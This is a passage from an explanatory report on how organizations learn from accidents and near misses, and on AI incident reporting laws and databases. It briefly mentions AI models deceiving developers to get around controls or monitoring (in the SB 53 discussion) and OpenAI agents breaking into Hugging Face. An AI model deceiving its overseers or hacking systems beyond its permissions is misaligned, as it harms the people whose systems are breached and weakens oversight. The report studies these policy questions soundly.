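| US gas pipelines | Operators' accident reports, 2002–2012 | Failures from human error and from other causes | Yes, into two kinds |
| US coal mines | 20,864 mines with 938 fatal accidents, 1983–2006 | Chance of a fatal accident | No |
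| Orbital launches, nine countries | More than 4,600 launches with 426 failures, 1957–2004 | Chance of a failed launch | No |
| Drug companies in the US market | 146 companies, 48 with a serious error, 1997–2004 | Patent applications, drug testing and articles about trials | No |

### Airlines learned more from varied accidents

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) describes two accidents that one airline had within a year, as told by an executive there. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the second, mechanics dealt with an engine warning light but forgot to put the drive covers back, and both engines lost oil in flight. Because the accidents seemed so different, the airline looked for what they had in common and found that the pilot and the mechanics had both been hurrying, in a culture that prized on-time departures. If both accidents had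 involved de-icing, the airline might only have made its rule about ice stricter.

To see whether this held more widely, two coders sorted the causes of all 1,346 events into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and turbulence. The researchers then measured how varied each airline's causes were:

variety = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the share of an airline's accident causes in category *i*. An airline whose accidents all had the same cause scores 0, and one with four equally common causes scores 1.39. The researchers used the previous three years of accidents and gave older ones less weight.

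Airlines with more varied accidents later had fewer accidents overall. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 1.66 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. This comparison adjusts for the number and severity of each airline's earlier accidents, and for its size, age and profits. Pilots and maintenance, ground and cabin crews made fewer errors, but equipment faults did not become less common.

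Airlines learned much less from repeated accidents. In the full sample, an airline that had already had a particular kind of error was no less likely to have it again. The exception was accidents with a single cause, such as one in 1995 when a Delta flight attendant ignored a warning to sit down during turbulence and was seriously injured. Among these, each earlier error reduced later errors of the same kind by about 16 percent. The researchers found no such improvement for accidents like Southwest's in 1997, which had six causes, including birds in an engine and an evacuation the captain didn't know about.

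Variety made no difference at the 12 largest airlines, which had 531 of the 1,346 events. Airlines with many types of aircraft instead improved as the whole industry flew more miles. They may have learned from other airlines' accidents, but better technology or stricter regulation could have had the same effect.

The study's main weakness is that Haunschild and Sullivan had accident reports but no record of what each airline did afterward. A thorough investigation tends to uncover more causes, and airlines that cooperate with thorough investigations may be safer for other reasons. The researchers also could not tell whether pilots made fewer errors or investigators had become less willing to blame them.

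### When fixing one problem makes another worse

The most worrying result comes from gas pipelines. *Driven to Distraction* (Park, Lehman and Ramanujam, 2023) found that after a failure caused by human error, pipeline operators had fewer failures from human error but more from other causes. Park, Lehman and Ramanujam think human error draws so much attention that people neglect other dangers. Operators also learned less from failures with other causes.

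A fix for one risk can therefore increase others. A law firm that responds to *Mata* by making everyone look up case names could increase the risk of other errors if its lawyers then spend less time reading the cases.

The pipeline study relies on operators' own accident reports to the regulator. A company that has just had to admit a worker's mistake has a reason to blame its next failure on equipment, which could produce some of the same pattern even if nothing about the pipelines changed. Park and colleagues support their explanation with simulations and an analysis of the reports' wording.

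The airline and pipeline results are compatible if learning depends on how people explain an accident. When they blame one on somebody's mistake, they may respond by supervising workers more closely, whereas after two very different accidents they have to ask what the two have in common.

### How long a coal mine stays safer

A coal mine that has just had a fatal accident becomes much safer for a while. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 24 years of American mining accidents in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*. The chance of another fatal accident at the same mine fell by about 85 percent over the next two years, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety*. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the chance of a fatal one by only 7 percent for a year.

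Madsen counted all fatal accidents together. But an 85 percent fall must include a drop in accidents unlike the first one, unless nearly all fatal accidents at a given mine are of the same kind.

The figure is uncertain because it could depend on a handful of accidents that did not happen. Madsen estimates that a typical mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years. At that rate, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents in the sample would be followed by another at the same mine within two years. The expected number would be higher if the mines that had accidents were larger or more dangerous than average, as they probably were.

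Madsen suspects that the lessons of an accident fade because people leave the mine. Annual turnover in the industry was 37 percent. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about 10 percent of the people who worked at a mine during an accident would still be there five years later, which is roughly when the protection from those lessons ended.

A fatal accident also made other American mines safer, though only by 2.5 to 3 percent. Across the country's thousands of mines, which had about 39 fatal accidents a year in this period, that means about one fewer each year. At the original mine, where another fatal accident was unlikely anyway, even an 85 percent reduction prevents less than a hundredth of an accident over two years. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from other mines learning from the accident. Their improvement was greatest after three or four years, probably because of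 tighter regulation.

### Did rocket launchers learn from failure?

Madsen and Vinit Desai of the University of Colorado Denver compared failed and successful rocket launches in *Failing to Learn* (2010). Organizations that had failed were less likely to fail later, and they seemed to learn little from success. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that after a year organizations kept 89 percent of what they learned from a failure but only 34 percent of what they learned from a success. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, they would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months.

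These estimates may be partly a product of the method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* examines a common approach in which researchers use an organization's running totals of successes and failures to predict its next result. The paper tests this approach on random data in which each of 1,000 attempts had the same 1 percent chance of failing. No learning was possible, but the method often showed statistically significant learning from failure.

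This happens because every stretch of data between two failures is a run of successes that ends in a failure. The total of past successes rises throughout the run, so success appears to make failure more likely. The model can then fit the data only if each failure brings the risk back down. As a result, organizations appear to learn from failures but not from successes, which is what Madsen and Desai reported.

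The paper cites the launch study and the airline study as examples of the approach but doesn't claim to refute either. Madsen and Desai allowed older experience to count less, which may reduce the problem. The airline study is even less vulnerable to it, because it counted only the previous three years and its main result concerns the variety of causes.

The paper then applies the common method to American liver transplants. The method showed strong learning from patients' deaths, but it showed about twice as much in random data with the same death rate. A better test used the next patient's outcome. Patients were slightly more likely to die within a day of surgery if the previous patient at that hospital had also died within a day, although the estimate is imprecise. Some temporary problem at the hospital may have affected both patients. Surgeons may have learned more than this test could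 detect, because it covered only the next few operations and would miss improvements that take months.

### NASA's second accident

NASA lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Some people had worried about the seals before the launch, but the decision to launch took no account of their views. NASA redesigned the joint that held the seals, and no shuttle was lost that way again. It also hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and strengthened its safety procedures, according to UT Austin News' *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016).

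As deadlines became more important, managers again began to treat potential problems as acceptable. In February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart during re-entry because foam insulation had damaged its wing at launch. A different part had failed on *Challenger*, but both times NASA had kept flying with a known fault because earlier flights had survived it. The board that investigated *Columbia* concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of the *Challenger* accident.

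After *Challenger*, NASA fixed the joint that had failed, but its broader changes, which might have prevented a different accident, did not last. The redesigned joint stayed in place whether or not anyone remembered the reason for it, while the safety staff needed managers to keep listening to them.

Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler developed a theory from NASA's two accidents and tested it on drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*. The serious errors they studied could lead to a drug's withdrawal or a new boxed warning on its label. After such an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles connected to clinical trials, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). The extra caution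 later declined. Polidoro said no company in the data managed to focus strongly on both safety and innovation at once.

The researchers tracked what companies worked on, not whether patients came to less harm. A company that loses a drug also loses revenue, so it may apply for fewer patents simply because it has less to spend on research. Shifting attention back to new drugs isn't always a mistake, since patients need those too, but it is dangerous for people to relax because nothing has gone wrong lately.

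When accidents are rare, a period without one is weak evidence of safety. A mine with the average risk in Madsen's study has a 96 percent chance of going ten years without a fatal accident, and a mine with twice that risk has a 92 percent chance. Managers of the riskier mine could easily believe it was safe.

### Learning from events that almost never happen

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organizations can learn from little experience. One approach is to learn more from a single event by recording many details besides its outcome and asking colleagues with different jobs and interests to interpret it. The other is to study near misses and imagine how events might have gone differently. Testing Volvo's braking on 20 simulated versions of Elaine Herzberg's movements is an example of the second approach.

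March and colleagues pointed out a risk in both approaches. People need to agree on what an event meant before they can act together, but the interpretation they agree on can be false. Near misses are especially ambiguous, because a pilot's narrow escape from a collision is evidence both that collisions can happen and that pilots can avoid them.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argued that managers count a near miss as a success and so feel safer after it. In one of their experiments, everyone saw the same data about the chance of failure, but only one group also read about earlier near misses. That group felt less at risk and was more willing to take the riskier option. The decision was hypothetical, so the effect may be larger or smaller in real projects.

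NASA made this mistake the year before the *Columbia* accident. Foam broke off during a launch of the shuttle *Atlantis* and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to investigate, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). After *Columbia*, investigators recommended 29 changes. Madsen and colleagues later found that NASA recognized more of its near misses when its leaders emphasized safety over goals such as efficiency, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*.

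A lawyer who gets away with filing an AI draft without reading the cases may have had a near miss too.

### Lessons that governments claim to have learned

Birkland's work on focusing events explains how a disaster gets a problem onto the agenda, but he is skeptical that officials then learn from it. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (2009), he argued that many official reports on the lessons of a disaster mainly serve to prove that somebody in authority has done something. They often appear before anyone can know what worked, and people generally ignore them. Showing that officials learned therefore requires more than a list of lessons; it requires evidence that they changed a policy because they understood the problem better, and that the change lasted.

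*Policy Shock* (2017), a book edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares how industrialized democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Some governments did little more than disguise inaction, while others tightened standards, required more disclosure or reorganized the agencies in charge. The book is based on ten case studies, so it can show how much the responses varied but not how often each kind occurs.

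Rules adopted after an oil disaster may address only that kind of accident or a wider range of hazards. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress required oil tankers to have double hulls. The rule made sense for tankers, but it could not have prevented the 2010 explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig, which caused a much larger spill. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, a British judge led a public inquiry into the causes. Britain then required offshore operators to write safety cases covering every hazard that could cause a major accident, so they had to look for dangers that had played no part in the explosion.

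### Why investigation is not enough

*Policy Shock* recommends permanent expert bodies that investigate the causes of a crisis. The cases of Piper Alpha and the airline that discovered its culture of hurrying support this advice. An outside investigator has less reason to stop at the first person who made a mistake. Madsen also wants investigators to focus more on what happened and less on punishment, but this is his opinion, since his data could not show why mines became safer.

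The airline data suggest that independent investigation alone does not ensure that airlines learn from accidents. The same federal agency investigated accidents at all 310 airlines, yet some learned much more than others. Good recommendations can also go unused. British Airways proposed changes to part of the Concorde in 1995, but investigators of the 2000 Air France Concorde crash found that Air France had never made them.

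Someone must also have the power to apply a lesson in places where the accident did not happen. In the coal figures, nearly all the benefit came from other mines. Finally, the lesson has to outlast the people who remember the accident. A physical change like NASA's redesigned joint lasts well but covers only one fault. Independent safety staff can watch for many kinds of fault, but they are easier to overrule once memory of the accident fades.

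### How much of this applies to AI?

The exact figures do not apply to AI. The five years of protection at a coal mine probably depended on how quickly miners changed jobs, and a company may replace its AI model several times in that period. The findings about attention and near misses are more likely to apply because they concern people, and lawyers and engineers are as prone as pipeline operators to watch one danger and neglect another.

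AI developers can spread a lesson much faster than a mining company can, and a fix in the software remains when employees leave. But a new version can lose an earlier version's improvements, as GPT-5.1 did when it invented more citations than the best version of GPT-4o. Anthropic's choice to train Mythos 5 without exercises in accepting blocked tasks resembles the drug companies' swing away from safety. Developers can guard against such losses by testing each new version for old failures, but these tests cover only known failures.

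The number of fields that use AI is a bigger obstacle. After a disaster at one coal mine, a federal agency could tighten the rules for all of them, but no agency has similar power over the lawyers, editors, consultants and scientists who all published invented references. Developers can make up for some of this by improving a model that all these people use, although that does not lead editors to check freelancers' work. The few large developers can also learn from each other quickly. Anthropic followed OpenAI's disclosure with its own within days, while other coal mines took three or four years to benefit fully from a disaster.

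AI developers can also rerun a failure many times, changing the task, the wording or the tools, whereas an airline cannot repeat a plane crash with small variations. Rerunning the failure should make it easier to find a general weakness behind one bad result, but only if the model behaves in the simulation as it does in real use.

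## Can incident reporting teach what headlines leave out?

People usually propose incident reporting when they want a profession to learn more than it can from one famous failure. Workers report small failures and near misses, analysts look for shared causes, and someone fixes those causes before they lead to a disaster. Airlines learned more from varied accidents than from repeated ones, and a good reporting system could provide that variety without the accidents. Aviation has used such a system for fifty years.

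### How pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but it had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked NASA to run such a system, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

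Anyone can file a report, including flight attendants, mechanics and air traffic controllers, but about half come from airline pilots. They send their reports to NASA because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licenses. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises not to seek the reports or use them to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the penalty for a person who meets four conditions:

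- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person reported it to NASA within 10 days.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove anything that could identify the people involved, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroy the original. If a report describes a hazard, they can alert whoever can fix it, and they discuss some alerts with the FAA every month. NASA also publishes a newsletter and a searchable database, but it can't order anyone to act.

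One alert in 2023 concerned confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standard, so an inspector checking for compliance would have found nothing to correct. The airport still agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge.

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It says the reports helped develop crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and question one another, and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from nonessential activities at critical stages of a flight. Both can prevent many kinds of accident, so if NASA is right, reports of small events contributed to broad changes.

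However, NASA is describing its own program and acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents it has prevented. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, credit the systematic study of incidents with a drastic fall in aviation accidents. But aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over those decades, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed.

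Like the number of news stories about AI failures, the number of incident reports can't measure risk. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, NASA received 39 percent fewer reports than in 2019, but that doesn't mean each flight was 39 percent safer.

### Warnings before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) described the many earlier warnings. Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport through one reporting program in less than five years, and NASA's system contained others.

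Automatic tracking found far more. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. FAA software also flagged 874 events in the area for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, partly because they were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule.

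After a near miss in the same area in 2013, local controllers had proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route, but FAA managers never adopted the idea. The controllers also asked for warnings about "hotspots" on pilots' charts, which the FAA refused because it used that term only for movement on the ground. Many helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

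NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) criticized the FAA for not analyzing the available data sufficiently or acting on it in time. More than a decade of warnings had not led the FAA to remove the dangerous stretch of the route from its charts, but it did so 44 days after the collision. The FAA then used tracking data and reports of near misses to look for similar conflicts at other airports, which it could not have done from news stories about one crash.

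Attention may still have gone mainly to the failure in the news. After the collision, ACSF, a safety organization for charter flights, found fewer coordination and communication problems in its own voluntary reports. It attributed the drop to increased scrutiny, and noted that attention to a specific kind of failure tends to reduce it within a year or two. The timing is consistent with a fix for that specific kind of failure, but pilots may also have reported fewer problems without having fewer.

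### AI databases start from the news

The AI Incident Database shares some of the aims of NASA's system but draws its reports from a much narrower range of sources. Agarwal and Nene found that it held 657 incidents in May 2024, and that four named people had submitted about half of them. Its most common sources were newspapers and technology magazines. A similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, held 905 incidents. Both let anyone submit an incident, but neither offered an incentive to do so.

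The two databases can include near misses, but not the ones nobody hears about, so using them to correct for the news repeats much of the selection that made certain failures famous. The AI Incident Database can also be slow. Reports of driverless-car incidents were delayed by an average of 170 days, according to Abraham and colleagues. It is still a useful source of examples, particularly for people in one field who missed a story about another.

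### What developers must report by law

Mandatory incident reporting could reveal failures that journalists never hear about. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set reporting requirements for developers of the most powerful models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares how these laws define what a company must report.

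| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National market surveillance authority | No |
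| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | Only some deception |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | State office in the Department of Financial Services | Only some deception |

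The American laws come closest to covering near misses in their clause on deception. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The clause excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law dealing with incident reporting.

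When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, California's SB 53 did not cover the breach, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's rule on loss of control applies only if someone dies or is injured. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, Newsom announced the next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

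A reporting law limited to serious harm makes it easier for companies to tell what they must report and lets officials give each case more attention. But such a law would not have required United to report its near miss in 1974. The federal crash-reporting order for driverless cars also leaves out near misses.

### Who finds out why it happened?

Sidhu's team sees the lack of standard rules for monitoring and reporting as a significant gap. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. Companies can't rely on software alone to do the job. In a study of cloud services running generative AI, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

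Even a complete set of reports would not explain the failures. In its template, the European Commission asks what went wrong and its likely cause, and leaves the definitive cause for a final report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, proposes asking more detailed questions from the start, including whether people relied too heavily on the system or misused it. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

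Investigators also need evidence saved at the time of the incident. To explain what an AI agent did, they might need its instructions, a record of its actions, a list of the tools it could use and any recent changes to its permissions. They would also want to know who approved its use and what safeguards were supposed to be in place. The NTSB could reconstruct Uber's crash because the car had kept detailed records, but a law firm may have only the finished draft. Keeping more records would help, but they could expose users' private information, and removing names doesn't always make records anonymous.

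### A false quotation caught before filing

Suppose a lawyer uses an AI tool to shorten a draft brief. A colleague then checks the quotations against the original opinions and finds one that the court never wrote. She deletes it, and the firm files an accurate brief.

Charlotin's database would not include this error because no court ruled on it. The European law would not require a report, since nobody suffered serious harm and an ordinary law firm's research tool is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The California and New York laws would not apply either. The AI Incident Database might accept the case as a near harm, but someone would first have to make it public, and a firm has little reason to disclose that it almost filed a false quotation.

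The firm could report the error to the company that made the tool. Sidhu's team found that the published safety frameworks of 6 of 11 leading AI developers include explicit channels for reporting problems. The company might then fix the tool for all its users, but lawyers who use other tools wouldn't learn what to check. If the firm told nobody, only the two colleagues would learn from the error. They might also decide that their system had worked and forget the error, since people tend to treat a near miss as a success.

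With a system like NASA's, the colleague could send a short confidential report to an independent body. An analyst could ask whether the false quotation appeared when the tool found the case or when it shortened the text. The question matters because Deloitte's staff and Richard Rollo, the Delaware lawyer, both used AI to shorten text in documents that turned out to contain false quotations. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if a hundred reports did, the analyst could warn lawyers, consultants and editors to check every quotation again after an AI tool edits a text.

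Unlike the story of *Mata*, that warning would cover quotations as well as invented cases and could reach other professions directly. NASA already runs a similar reporting system for railroads, so people outside a profession can collect its reports.

### Would anyone report, and would anyone act?

Lawyers and companies might not report their mistakes, because a report could become evidence against them. The FAA can offer pilots protection because it controls the penalties it waives. A state bar could promise not to discipline a lawyer over an honest error, but it could not stop a client from suing or a judge from imposing a sanction. Lawyers also have to protect their clients' confidences, and an analyst who removed the details of a case to protect them might remove the ones that explained the error. A reporting system could sensibly start with errors caught before filing, since there is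 usually little to punish.

Employees who report on their own company take a different risk. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed the group of workers it protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. But broad protection could shield someone who is repeatedly careless. The FAA's conditions deal with this fairly well, because they protect an honest mistake but not a deliberate violation or a second recorded violation within five years.

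A system that accepted reports of every AI error could also receive far more than anyone could read. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had filed a report each week, analysts would have received more than 21,000 reports a month, about twice as many as NASA now gets. Most would probably be trivial. Too many warnings can make people less attentive to the important ones. Homendy cites estimates that 81 to 87 percent of the automated conflict alerts air traffic controllers receive are a nuisance, and warns that this may make controllers less responsive to real danger.

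Collecting only serious cases would hide small errors that do a lot of harm in total, though it would reduce the number of reports. A better approach would be to accept brief reports from professionals, group similar ones automatically, and have people examine a sample from each group and anything that looks dangerous. NASA already combines reports of the same event and analyzes only some of them in depth. It has issued about one alert for every 280 reports.

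The Washington collision is a more serious warning, because people had sent the reports and the FAA had the data. The FAA probably would not have moved the helicopter route just because it received more reports. After the collision, the NTSB recommended that close encounters be defined objectively, recorded in a public database, and promptly reported to everyone involved. An incident reporting system for AI could send similar notices to the maker of a faulty tool and the professional bodies whose members use it. It could also require them to state publicly what they changed, or why they changed nothing.
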